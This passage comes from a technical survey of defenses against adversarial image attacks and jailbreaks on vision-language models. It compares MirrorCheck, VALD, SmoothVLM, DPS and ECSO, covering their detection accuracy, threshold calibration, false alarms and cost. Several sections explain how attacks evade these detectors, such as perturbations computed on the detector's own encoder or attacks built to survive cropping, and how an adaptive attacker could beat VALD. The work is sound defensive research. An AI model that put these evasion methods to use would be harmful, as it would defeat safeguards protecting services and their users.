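One explanation is that many of the attacks on MiniGPT-4 failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the paper that introduced AttackVLM, scores each answer by its similarity to the target text. The transfer attack raised this score from 0.417 to 0.522 for MiniGPT-4 and from 0.402 to 0.700 for UniDiffuser. *Chain of Attack* (2024), which tested transferred attacks on several vision-language models, also found that models with more parameters were harder to fool. If the model still describes an attacked photo correctly, the generated picture resembles the photo and MirrorCheck has no mismatch to detect.

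This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same attack moved Img2Prompt's answers even less, from 0.461 to 0.476, and MirrorCheck still detected most attacks on that model. An answer can become wrong without coming close to the target, and *Chain of Attack* found that large models are much easier to mislead into unrelated answers than into answers the attacker chose. The similarities suggest that MiniGPT-4's answers kept more of the true content. In the smaller test, its attacked photos had an average similarity of 0.530 to the regenerated pictures, compared with 0.380 for Img2Prompt. Its clean photos also had the lowest average of all five models, 0.624, and both differences contributed to the overlap between its clean and attacked photos.

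CIDER and JailGuard may have done better because they can detect a perturbation that has not changed the caption. If MirrorCheck misses a perturbed photo that the model describes correctly, the miss counts as an error in these accuracies, even though the photo has done no harm yet. Whether such misses matter depends on the defender's aim, since a defender who wants to identify attackers would still want to detect these photos.

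### When attacked images score higher than clean ones

In the UniDiffuser columns of the noise table, attacked images score higher than clean ones, the same reversal already mentioned for the ViT-B/32 encoder. In the test with 1,000 images of each kind, attacked images scored 0.807 and clean ones 0.750, and the detector flagged 36.8% of the attacked images and 63.6% of the clean ones.

Fares and colleagues confirm that the reversal occurs when the detector's encoder is the same one that the attacker used to compute the perturbations for that model. The transfer attack maximizes the similarity between E(attacked photo) and E(picture generated from the target sentence). MirrorCheck measures the similarity between E(attacked photo) and E(picture generated from the model's caption), and if the attack succeeds, that caption resembles the target sentence. The attacker has therefore already optimized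 nearly the same quantity that the detector measures, without knowing that the detector exists. In these tests, the attacker and the detector also both used Stable Diffusion to generate the picture.

Clean photos lack this advantage because their captions are true but incomplete, so the regenerated picture shows a different armchair in a different room. But PGD can move an attacked photo's embedding very close to that of a particular picture.

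Other results support this explanation. ViT-B/32 works normally when the attacked model is BLIP, BLIP-2 or Img2Prompt, reaching accuracies of 0.837 to 0.898 against the transfer attack. It also reaches 0.888 against the query attack on UniDiffuser. That attack estimates its gradient from the model's outputs instead of computing it on ViT-B/32. The OpenCLIP encoder, which has the same architecture but different training data, reaches 0.900 against the transfer attack on UniDiffuser when UniDiffuser is also the generator. The problem therefore lies in the particular weights, not the architecture.

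Switching generators gave mixed results. With UniDiffuser's own generator and the original encoder, the two averages were almost equal (0.765 and 0.764) and accuracy was 0.470. With ControlNet, the attacked average fell to 0.554 and accuracy rose to 0.895. The drop is puzzling because an embedding close to one picture of the target should be fairly close to any other good picture of it. A defender can't rely on a new generator to solve the problem.

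Adding noise to the encoder's weights helped little. At a noise level of 0.001, attacked images still scored higher than clean ones, and at 0.005 they scored only slightly lower (0.789 versus 0.799). Larger amounts ruined the encoder. Clean images scored clearly higher only when the noise was confined to a normalization layer near the encoder's input, where a level of 0.1 gave averages of 0.785 for clean images and 0.698 for attacked ones. In the last normalization layer, attacked images still scored higher even at a noise level of 0.5.

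Fares and colleagues recommend averaging the similarities from several encoders. With all five CLIP encoders, accuracy on the problematic test rose from 0.366 to 0.87. This was still slightly lower than with any of the four unaffected encoders alone, because the fifth shifted the average in the wrong direction. A defender could instead use the lowest of the five similarities, so that one fooled encoder could not hide a mismatch, but this would probably cause more false alarms unless the threshold were lower.

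The same failure could easily affect a system built today. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) computes its encoder-based attacks on CLIP's ViT-L/14, which it describes as a widely used choice. The open vision-language models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo contain the same encoder, and it is one of the five encoders in MirrorCheck's tests. A defender who scores images with ViT-L/14 should expect targeted attacks computed on it to pass more easily than clean photos.

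### Captions that reveal nothing

MirrorCheck can also fail when the attacker has not touched its encoder, because the caption may contain too little evidence of an attack.

A poor caption can make a clean image look attacked. If a model describes a clean photo as "a picture of an object", the generator has almost no information about the photo, so the similarity is low. The lowest similarity for a clean photo with BLIP-2 and RN50 was 0.151, well below the average for attacked ones. A good caption doesn't help if the generator cannot draw what it describes, and Fares and colleagues name the generator's quality as their method's main limitation. Charts, screenshots and scanned documents are likely to cause more false alarms than ImageNet photos, because their content depends on exact text and layout that a short caption omits.

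Attacks that target random COCO captions are easy to detect, because a sentence about a kitchen rarely fits a photo of a dog. A real attacker may want a caption closer to the true content, such as one that describes the same street but gives the wrong speed on a traffic sign. The picture generated from that caption would resemble the input about as much as one generated from a true caption.

The closest test of this is in image classification, where Fares and colleagues used the predicted class name as the caption. They attacked MobileNet, an ImageNet classifier, with FGSM (one gradient step) and BIM (several steps). Both attacks were untargeted, so they could move the prediction to any wrong class, and ImageNet has many similar classes, including over a hundred dog breeds. With RN50, attacked images had average similarities of 0.520 and 0.503, higher than for any attack in the earlier results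 table, and accuracy was about 0.75. Class names also describe images less well than captions do, which probably explains part of the drop.

On CIFAR-10, attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier were among the hardest to detect. With RN50, detection accuracy was 0.625 for DeepFool and 0.590 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 0.750 for FGSM with a large budget of 0.1 (about 26/255). Such small changes often lead to a neighboring class, but FGSM's heavy noise may also contribute to the gap by lowering the similarity by itself.

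Fares and colleagues report that MirrorCheck detected far more attacks on classifiers than feature squeezing did, with scores of 0.925 and 0.208 on CIFAR-10, for example. The 0.208 is unlikely to be accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, because a detector that flagged nothing would score 0.5. It is probably the share of attacked images that feature squeezing caught, so the comparison exaggerates MirrorCheck's lead.

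This defense may miss attacks that change the model's answer to a question without changing how it describes the picture. For example, an attacker may want the model to count three people instead of two, or to comply with a harmful request. An image generated from the answer "three" has little to do with the input, whether or not there was an attack. If the defender asks for a caption instead, an attack computed for a different question may leave the caption intact, and the image passes. Fares and colleagues' question-answering tests may not cover this case, because they follow the settings of Zhao and colleagues, whose default question asks for the content of the image and so effectively asks for a caption.

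Jailbreaks are the clearest example, since a model can describe an image correctly and still obey the harmful request that comes with it. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), another version of the paper that retested CIDER, tested MirrorCheck on five jailbreak attacks. MirrorCheck's average AUROC was 0.55 on LLaVA, 0.49 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.58 on CogVLM, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

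Two of the five attacks perturb pixels, and MirrorCheck's results on them were erratic:

| Pixel attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAJM | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| UMK | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The 0.93 shows that a jailbreak image can sometimes disturb the description as well, but a defender cannot count on it. The values well below 0.5 mean that attacked images usually matched their regenerated pictures better than clean images did. This may have little to do with the attacks, because Liang and colleagues took the clean and attacked inputs from different datasets, and some pictures are easier to regenerate than others. But when they replaced the clean inputs with a third dataset, the averages fell by no more than about 0.05. This detector is therefore a poor choice for a defender mainly concerned with jailbreaks.

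## Comparing and merging the answers given to altered copies of the image

A defender can also test a model's answer without generating a picture, by asking the model the same question about several altered copies of the image and comparing the answers as text. These defenses assume that cropping, blur, masking or compression damages a perturbation more than it damages real content, so the answers should agree if the image is clean and differ if it has been attacked.

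*PDA* varies the question instead of the image. In its examples, this corrected answers about the type of a soup or the color of someone's clothing. ATAC, a repair method for CLIP, uses altered copies of the image but compares their embeddings and produces no text.

### The four stages of VALD

VALD, which Kadvil and colleagues published in February 2026, both detects attacks and repairs the answer. The first stage sorts out clean images cheaply. It makes K = 10 altered copies T₁(x), T₂(x) and so on of the image x, and passes them through the protected model's own vision encoder z together with the original. The image counts as clean if

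(1/K) · Σₖ sim( z(x), z(Tₖ(x)) ) ≥ τ

where sim is the similarity of two embeddings. Kadvil and colleagues set τ using clean images alone, so that about 95% of them pass. If an image passes, the model answers as usual and the other stages do not run.

If the average similarity is below τ, the model receives the same instruction 11 times, once with the original image and once with each copy. In the experiments, the instruction was to give a short description of the image.

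The third stage compares the 11 answers, using a test that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues developed in *JailGuard* (2023) to detect jailbreaks and other manipulated prompts. A small sentence encoder turns every answer into an embedding, and the test computes the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ for each pair of answers. Row i of the resulting matrix shows how similar answer i is to all the answers, including itself. Dividing the row by its sum gives numbers that add up to 1, like a probability distribution:

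Qᵢ(k) = Sᵢₖ / Σₘ |Sᵢₘ|

Two answers with the same meaning have nearly the same distribution. The test measures the difference between two distributions by their Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if they are identical:

Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) · log( Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k) )

If any entry of the matrix D exceeds a second threshold, VALD treats the image as attacked. Otherwise it returns the original answer.

In the VALD experiments, the model LLaVA described an attacked photo of a dog with a frisbee as a red fire hydrant. The example below is based on that case, but it uses invented captions and similarities and only two altered copies of the photo.

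| Image | Caption | Similarity to captions 1, 2, 3 | Distribution Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1. A red fire hydrant on a sidewalk. | 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.71, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Blurred copy | 2. A dog catches a frisbee in a field. | 0.2, 1, 0.8 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 |
| Compressed copy | 3. A dog jumps for a frisbee on the grass. | 0.2, 0.8, 1 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 |

The divergence between the hydrant caption and the first dog caption (D₁₂) is 1.08, and the divergence between the two dog captions (D₂₃) is 0.02. JailGuard's threshold for images on the model MiniGPT-4 was 0.025, so only D₁₂ would trigger the alarm.

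JailGuard compares only the answers about the altered copies, whereas VALD also includes the answer about the original. This matters if the alterations remove the attack from every copy, because then only the answer about the original differs. On its own image dataset of 600 clean and 400 attacked inputs, JailGuard classified 82.90% correctly, compared with the 60% that labeling every input clean would have scored. Half of the attacked inputs used words written in the image instead of a perturbation.

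In the fourth stage, an external language model merges the answers without seeing the image. Kadvil and colleagues used Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. In the prompt, they tell the model that all the captions describe one image and that it should treat the caption of the unaltered version with particular caution. The model then lists the objects in each caption, counts how often each one occurs, keeps what most captions confirm, and drops whatever appears only in the unaltered version's caption.

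For one attacked photo, the original caption described a coconut beauty product, while the captions of the altered copies described a wooden bench in a snowy park. The merged caption kept the bench, the snow and the trees. It left out a bird on the bench, a green object in a tree and a black-and-white look, because only a few captions mentioned them. The rule removes remnants of the attack, but also true details that only a few captions include.

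### Merging compared with voting

SmoothVLM, an older defense, chooses one of the answers instead of merging them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, designed it against adversarial patches, small areas in which the attacker may change the pixels without limit. It masks random pixels in each copy, sorts the answers into two groups, and returns a random answer from the larger group. If each copy escapes the attack with probability α, the probability that at least half of N copies escape is

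Σₜ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 to t = N (for even N)

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, α = 0.8 gives a probability of 99%, but α = 0.4 gives only 37%. Voting helps a lot if most copies escape the attack, and more copies make things worse if most of them do not.

Sun and colleagues formed the two groups by checking whether each answer matched the attacker's target, which a real defender doesn't know. When Kadvil and colleagues reimplemented SmoothVLM, they compared each copy's caption with the original's instead. They also tested a version that votes on VALD's altered copies, which shows how much of VALD's success comes from the copies and how much from merging.

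The main test used 1,000 COCO photos, three small vision-language models and a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the budget in MirrorCheck's main tests. MF-ii, the transfer variant of AttackVLM, and MixAttack both target the vision encoder, while M-Attack is a black-box attack. The score is the similarity between the sentence embeddings of the model's caption and a correct caption.

| Model | Attack | No defense | SmoothVLM | Vote on VALD's copies | VALD |
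|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 0.722 | 0.713 | 0.722 | 0.723 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MF-ii | 0.268 | 0.679 | 0.703 | 0.716 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.653 | 0.685 | 0.701 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.673 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | None | 0.703 | 0.680 | 0.690 | 0.705 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | MF-ii | 0.217 | 0.663 | 0.674 | 0.706 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | MixAttack | 0.305 | 0.651 | 0.676 | 0.709 |
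| MiniGPT-v2 | M-Attack | 0.261 | 0.622 | 0.627 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 0.723 | 0.702 | 0.718 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | MF-ii | 0.534 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.711 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | MixAttack | 0.565 | 0.660 | 0.695 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | M-Attack | 0.484 | 0.668 | 0.680 | 0.689 |

VALD brings the captions of attacked photos close to the level of clean ones. A simple vote on the altered copies already recovers most of the loss, and merging the captions adds between 0.009 and 0.033 to the score. Part of that gain is probably unrelated to the attack, because a larger language model that combines 11 captions writes a better one. When Kadvil and colleagues also merged captions for every clean photo, MiniGPT-v2's clean score rose from 0.703 to 0.726.

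The similarity score also stays high when a caption gets the number of people or the color of a car wrong, so these results mainly show that VALD restores the subject of the photo.

VALD detected at least 99% of the attacked photos on LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2. On Qwen3-VL it detected 98.7% for MF-ii, 95.5% for M-Attack and 91.2% for MixAttack. Missing the rest had little effect, since merging the captions of every attacked photo would have raised the scores by at most 0.002. Evidently, most of the missed attacks had barely changed the caption.

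Kadvil and colleagues also compared VALD with FARE, a defense that retrains the vision encoder on attacked images. On LLaVA, FARE scored between 0.517 and 0.586 on the three attacks and lowered the clean score to 0.672. FARE was trained with an attack budget of only 4/255, which partly explains why it did worse than VALD. But with the attacks at 8/255, FARE scored 0.617 to 0.671, compared with 0.702 to 0.726 for VALD.

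### An attack that survives cropping

M-Attack was the hardest attack for VALD on all three models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, built it to transfer to commercial models, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. At every step, the attack takes a random crop covering between half and all of the image, enlarges it to full size, and moves its embedding toward that of the target image in several CLIP models at once. Li and colleagues found that having to work in many different crops makes the perturbation concentrate on the central parts of the image and carry recognizable details of the target.

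VALD's crops keep 95% of the width and height, well within the range that M-Attack is designed to withstand. When Kadvil and colleagues used only crops as copies, LLaVA scored 0.359 under M-Attack, compared with 0.360 without any defense, so cropping gave no protection. Masking alone gave 0.687, strong JPEG compression 0.701 and blur 0.707.

Blur alone also did slightly better than VALD's mixture on the other two attacks, and equally well on clean photos. Kadvil and colleagues still prefer the mixture because a defender doesn't know which alteration the attacker has prepared for. The mixture is somewhat less accurate against M-Attack because the useless crops add wrong captions to the merge.

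More copies help up to a point. With M-Attack on LLaVA, VALD's score rose from 0.398 with two copies to 0.673 with ten, then fell to 0.640 with twelve. Kadvil and colleagues suggest that with too many captions, the same error recurs often enough that the language model no longer treats it as an exception. Larger perturbations have a similar effect. At a budget of 24/255, VALD scored 0.623 under M-Attack, below SmoothVLM's 0.648.

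Kadvil and colleagues report no attack optimized against the complete pipeline. M-Attack comes closest, but it predates VALD and is optimized to withstand only one of VALD's four alterations. An attacker who knows VALD could average the loss over crops, masks, blur and compression while computing the perturbation. This would also help the image pass the first stage, because a perturbation that has the same effect in every copy keeps the copies' embeddings close to the original's. If the image passes, VALD returns the attacked answer without merging any answers. The scores in the table therefore apply only to attackers who have not prepared for VALD.

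Sun and colleagues tested SmoothVLM against an adaptive attacker who optimized a patch across random masks. The attack almost always failed. But they acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to small perturbations spread over the whole image, so their result doesn't show that it would withstand the attacks in the VALD experiments.

### Partial views as hints

An earlier defense, DPS, comes from *Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It has the model describe three crops of the image and answer the question for each. The model then receives the full image again, with short versions of these answers as hints, and gives its final answer. In a few examples, Zhou and colleagues had noticed that wrong hints rarely changed a model's answer about a clean image but easily changed its answer about an attacked one.

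The tests of DPS used only images that had fooled the undefended model. With DPS, attacks meant to mislead the model still succeeded in 31% of cases on Qwen-VL-Plus and 39% on both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. With SmoothVLM, they succeeded in 91%, 76% and 88% of cases, respectively. Most of these images contained misleading words, such as a handwritten label next to an object, and one of the three crops in DPS deliberately cuts out text. The results are therefore little evidence of how well DPS handles invisible perturbations. The only dataset with optimized noise contains jailbreaks, and on these, a version of DPS that also warns the model about harmful topics reduced the success rate to between 4% and 19%.

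DPS uses much smaller crops than VALD. One is half the size of the image and another is between a quarter and a half, at or beyond the limit of the crop sizes M-Attack prepares for, so these crops might disrupt M-Attack even though VALD's do not. Zhou and colleagues say DPS fails most often because an attack survives cropping, and they report no adaptive test. Kadvil and colleagues left DPS out of their comparison because it needs stronger models than the ones they tested.

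Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the defenses reduce the quality of normal answers. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of questions about ordinary pictures, SmoothVLM lowered Qwen-VL-Plus's score from 57.3 to 47.3 and GPT-4o mini's from 69.3 to 52.4. With DPS and an added safety check, the models scored 54.8 and 66.8. On tasks that require reading text, Qwen-VL-Plus's score fell from 56.4 to 41.9 under SmoothVLM. In the VALD experiments, SmoothVLM reduced the score for clean photos by only 0.009 to 0.023. This is most likely because a short caption does not depend on small print, which makes tests with captions alone a poor guide to how a defense affects questions about details.

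### Answering from text alone

VALD's language model cannot check the image when captions disagree. For one noisy photo of two motorcycles, the captions for most of the altered copies mentioned three. The language model chose three and attributed the captions that mentioned two to cropping. Counting how often a claim occurs cannot correct an error that appears in most of the captions.

VALD can pass on instructions other than caption requests, but Kadvil and colleagues tested only captions. Questions with short answers are likely to be harder. Sentence embeddings of "two" and "three" are probably so similar that the divergence test would miss the change. Blur or compression can also make small print in a document unreadable.

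ECSO, an older defense against harmful answers, provides some evidence of how much information a caption loses. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the model first answers normally, then checks whether its answer is harmful. If it flags the answer as harmful, it writes a caption guided by the user's question and answers again using the caption instead of the image. The language model's safety training works better without the image. On images that combined a generated picture with harmful words, the share of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 32.1% to 86.4%. On another dataset, keeping the image alongside the caption reduced the share from 91.8% to 85.6%.

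The loss of information lowers accuracy when ECSO mistakes a normal question for a harmful one. When Gou and colleagues tested the model ShareGPT4V-7B, this happened with 4.24% of the questions in MMBench, a multiple-choice test. Overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 66.1% with captions written for the question, and to 65.8% with generic captions written without seeing it. Since the other questions were unaffected, accuracy on the misjudged ones must have dropped by roughly 9 points with the question-specific captions and 17 with the generic ones. In one example, the answer depended on the positions of two elephants, which the generic caption left out.

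Captioning the image with the question in view preserves more of what the user needs, but it does not remove an attack, because the model still works from the attacked image. ECSO also skips this step if the first answer is wrong but harmless. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, misleading images succeeded against ECSO in 89% to 100% of cases on average, depending on the model.

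## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms and cost

The detectors described so far give each image one or more scores. To turn a score into an alarm, the defender has to pick a threshold, which affects both the running cost and the number of errors.

### Choosing the threshold with or without attacked images

Fares and colleagues chose MirrorCheck's threshold from the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. They picked the point where the difference between the two rates was largest. The curve depends on the attacked images used to draw it, so the best threshold for one attack may be wrong for another, and a deployed detector needs one threshold for all attacks. With BLIP-2 and the RN50 encoder, the false positive rate was 11.9% in the transfer attack test and 8.2% in the query attack test. The paper lists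 the same similarity scores for clean images in both tests, so the thresholds must have differed.

The published rates don't quite fit the stated rule either. In nearly every test, the false positive rate is about equal to the share of attacks missed, which suggests the threshold was set where the two error rates are equal. In the UniDiffuser test where attacked images scored higher than clean ones, the detector flagged more clean images than attacked ones. Maximizing the difference between the shares of attacked and clean images flagged could not have led to this threshold, because the difference here is negative and flagging nothing would give 0.

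Medical researchers call this difference Youden's index, and Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that using it implies a judgment about costs. Let π be the share of images that are attacked, C_miss the cost of a missed attack and C_false the cost of a false alarm. The average cost of errors per image is

π · C_miss · (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) · C_false · FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The threshold that minimizes this cost is the one that maximizes

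TPR − w · FPR, with w = (1 − π) · C_false / (π · C_miss)

Youden's index sets w to 1. If half of all images are attacked, this amounts to assuming that a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, it amounts to assuming that a missed attack is 999 times as bad. A defender who thinks the ratio is closer to 100 should set w to about 10, which gives a stricter threshold and fewer false alarms.

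Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold for VALD's first check using only clean images, so that 95% of them pass. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) used the same rule for an early detector of attacks on classifiers, because most real inputs are benign and a detector with many false alarms would be useless for many security tasks, however accurate it was. The rule lets the defender set the false positive rate directly, without guessing the attack. Attacked images are still needed to measure how many attacks the detector catches.

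### Why the false positive rate drifts from its target

A threshold chosen on the test images fits the peculiarities of those images, so the reported results will look better than later results on new images. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, count this among ten common pitfalls, and they found at least three of them in each of 30 papers from leading security conferences. Choosing the threshold on a separate validation set avoids the problem.

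Even then, the rate on new images will rarely match the target. *PASA* (2024), which also calibrates its detector without attacks, therefore reports the false positive rates measured on test images for thresholds meant to give 1%, 5% and 10%. VALD's first check aims for 5%, and a later check clears some of the clean photos it flags. The complete detector still flagged 4.0% of clean photos on LLaVA and 7.0% on Qwen3-VL.

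Setting a threshold for a low false alarm rate also requires many clean images. With 1,000 images, the threshold for a 0.1% rate depends on the single most unusual image. Even if a test on 1,000 clean images produces no false alarms, the result is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%.

The largest errors occur when the clean images change in kind. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector that counts how many attack-related features an image activates inside the model. It doesn't compare the image with a text, but its threshold comes from clean images in the same way, with a target of 2%. One test used ordinary photos for calibration and medical images for testing. The test sets held equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so the false positive rates follow from the published precision (the share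 of alarms that are correct) and the true positive rate:

| Detector, calibrated on photos and tested on medical images | Clean images flagged | Attacked images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with average internal activations | 98% | 100% |
| SAEgis, one layer | 41% | 92% |
| SAEgis, three layers | 13% | 97% |
| PIP (attention during an irrelevant question) | 2% | 89% |

PIP kept its false positive rate at the target, but it caught only 28% to 48% of attacks when calibrated on medical images and tested on photos. A stable false positive rate therefore does not guarantee that a detector still catches attacks.

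Kadvil and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when they moved from COCO photos to Flickr8k, another photo collection. VALD still caught nearly all attacks but flagged more clean images, and they conclude that each kind of data needs its own threshold. If a service starts to receive screenshots or scanned forms, its operators should recalibrate the threshold before relying on the alarms.

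A defender can also account for harmless variation when calibrating the threshold. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), on robot-control models, adds patches of random noise to clean training images and sets the threshold so that fewer than 5% of the patched images raise an alarm. On clean images without patches, the average false positive rate was 1.7% for one model and 0.9% for another, and the detector caught 97.8% and 93.8% of attacked observations, respectively. A chat service could similarly include compressed, resized and badly lit photos in its calibration set.

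### How many alarms are correct

Precision depends on how common attacks are. In the same notation as before, it is

π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

In the test with UniDiffuser, RN50 and the transfer attack, MirrorCheck had a true positive rate of 0.917 and a false positive rate of 0.085. With 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean images, that means 917 correct alarms and 85 false ones, a precision of over 91%. Suppose a service instead receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are attacked. The same detector catches about 92 of the 100 but also flags about 8,490 of the 99,900 clean images, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

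The other detectors have the same problem to different degrees. The table applies their published rates to the same 100,000 images. The rates come from tests with different models and attacks, so the table isn't a ranking.

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck (UniDiffuser, RN50) | 91.7% | 8.5% | 92 | 8,490 | 1.1% |
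| Response profile (CIFAR-10, PGD) | 92.9% | 5% | 93 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| VALD (LLaVA, MF-ii) | 99.8% | 4.0% | 100 | 3,996 | 2.4% |
| PIP (attack on the language model) | 96.5% | 1% | 97 | 999 | 8.8% |
| Invented detector | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

VALD catches nearly every attack but has lower precision than the hypothetical detector, which misses one attack in ten. When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching the last few attacks does.

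Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson described it for intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers still have no clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a detector of malicious commands produced many more false alarms than expected when it ran on live data from many clients, enough to hide the real attacks from the analysts who would have to check the alarms.

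Two common performance measures, accuracy and AUROC, do not show what share of alarms are false when attacks are rare. Fares and colleagues used both when they increased the share of clean images in their test from 50% to 99.9% and concluded that MirrorCheck remains reliable when attacks are rare. But AUROC does not depend on the mix of clean and attacked images, and if 99.9% of the images are clean, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. Kadvil and colleagues also reported precision, the share of alarms that are correct. When the share of attacked images fell from 50% to 5%, VALD's accuracy against the MF-ii attack fell only from 0.979 to 0.962, but its precision fell from 0.962 to 0.568.

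The most useful figure to ask for is the true positive rate when the false positive rate is 1% or 0.1% on clean images like those the service will receive. By the formula above, at least half of the alarms will be correct only if the false positive rate is no higher than π · TPR / (1 − π), which is 0.09% if one image in 1,000 is attacked and the detector catches 90% of attacks. The true positive rate also depends on which attacked images the test counted. *Feature Squeezing* measures detection separately for attacks that fooled the model, attacks that failed and legitimate images. Unlike a false alarm on a legitimate image, an alarm on a failed attack is useful because it can reveal an attacker early.

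### What detection costs to run

MirrorCheck takes about 15 seconds per image on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. Generating the caption takes 0.2 seconds, generating the new picture takes 5, and computing the similarity takes 10. Checking 100,000 images on one card would take more than 17 days.

Fares and colleagues state that reducing the generation steps from 50 to 10 cuts the total time to 1.2 seconds, with a slight loss in detection. This total matches 0.2 seconds for the caption plus 1 second for the picture, but omits the 10 seconds for calculating similarity, which would bring it to 11.2 seconds. Those 10 seconds probably include loading the encoders, since encoding two images should take much less time. A service that keeps the encoders in memory might get close to 1.2 seconds.

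Detectors that need only an image encoder are far faster. On an NVIDIA A100 data-center GPU, Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured about 6 milliseconds per image to compute the highest class probability and about 30 to compute their full response profile, which encodes the image and three altered copies. Leaving out the copies reduced the time to 13 milliseconds but, in their test on CIFAR-10, lowered the true positive rate at 5% false positives from 92.9% to 86.6%.

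VALD keeps its average cost down by running the expensive stages only on suspicious images. Captioning an image with LLaVA takes 1.8 seconds without a defense and 1.9 seconds with the first check, which about 95% of clean images pass. The remaining stages add 21 seconds, almost all of it for captioning the original and its copies. If a share p of images fails the first check, the average time is about

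1.9 + 21 · p seconds, where p = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

and both rates refer to the first check alone. In the table below, the times for 50% and 5% attacked images are measurements by Kadvil and colleagues. The others follow from the formula, assuming that the first check stops every attack.

| Images attacked | Clean images that fail the first check | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 5% | 12.8 s |
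| 5% | about 5% | 3.8 s |
| 0.1% | 5% | 3.0 s |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.1 s |
| 0.1% | 40% | 10.3 s |

When attacks are rare, false alarms account for nearly all the extra time, so a threshold that no longer suits the incoming images can more than triple the computing time. An attacker can also slow the service by flooding it with noisy images that fail the first check, because each one takes 22.9 seconds instead of 1.9. SmoothVLM, which has no such check, takes 52.7 seconds for every image.

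A defender could place a fast detector in front of MirrorCheck in the same way. If it takes 0.03 seconds and passes 95% of clean images, the average time falls from 15 seconds to about 0.8. Requiring both detectors to raise an alarm also reduces false alarms. At the rates in the precision table, and assuming independent errors, the response profile and MirrorCheck together would flag about 425 of the 99,900 clean images, and about 17% of alarms would be correct. But they would catch only 85 of the 100 attacks, because an attack missed by either detector raises no alarm. The reduction in false alarms is likely to be smaller in practice, because an unusual clean image may well trigger both detectors.

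### What to do with a flagged image

The number of false alarms a defender can tolerate depends on what happens after an alarm. If the service refuses flagged images, then at MirrorCheck's rates it would refuse one legitimate image in twelve. Suppose a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Without a detector, the 100 attacks in the example do as much harm as 10,000 refusals. With MirrorCheck, the eight or so missed attacks and 8,490 false alarms do as much harm as about 9,300 refusals, so the detector is barely worth having even before counting the cost of running it. With PIP's rates, the total harm would equal about 1,350 refusals.

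Having a person review each alarm avoids most wrongful refusals, but the work grows with the number of alarms. At an assumed 30 seconds each, MirrorCheck's roughly 8,580 alarms would take about 72 hours to review. The reviewer also needs to see the model's answer, because an adversarial image usually looks normal and only its mismatch with the answer reveals the attack.

A defense can tolerate the most false alarms when it repairs flagged images. When VALD flags a clean photo, it takes another 21 seconds and returns a merged caption, which in the COCO tests was on average at least as good as the original. A 5% false positive rate is therefore acceptable, though less so for questions about small details that the merged text may lose. A service can also repair flagged images by default and ask a person to review only those where the repaired answer contradicts the original and a mistake would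 be serious, as with a payment or a medical image.

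## Repairing the image with a counterattack steered by class descriptions

VALD repairs a model's wrong answer after the model has processed the image. A defender can also repair the image, by changing its pixels again before the model classifies it. This counterattack uses projected gradient descent, the same method the attacker uses, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Most later work builds on the test-time counterattack (TTC), which Xing and colleagues published in March 2025 and which uses no text. Later methods added text because TTC has no target to move the image toward.

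### Pushing the image away from its own embedding

The defender receives an image x that may have been attacked and does not know its correct class. TTC searches for the perturbation δ that moves the image's embedding as far as possible from its present position:

maximize ‖ f(x + δ) − f(x) ‖, with no pixel value changing by more than 4/255

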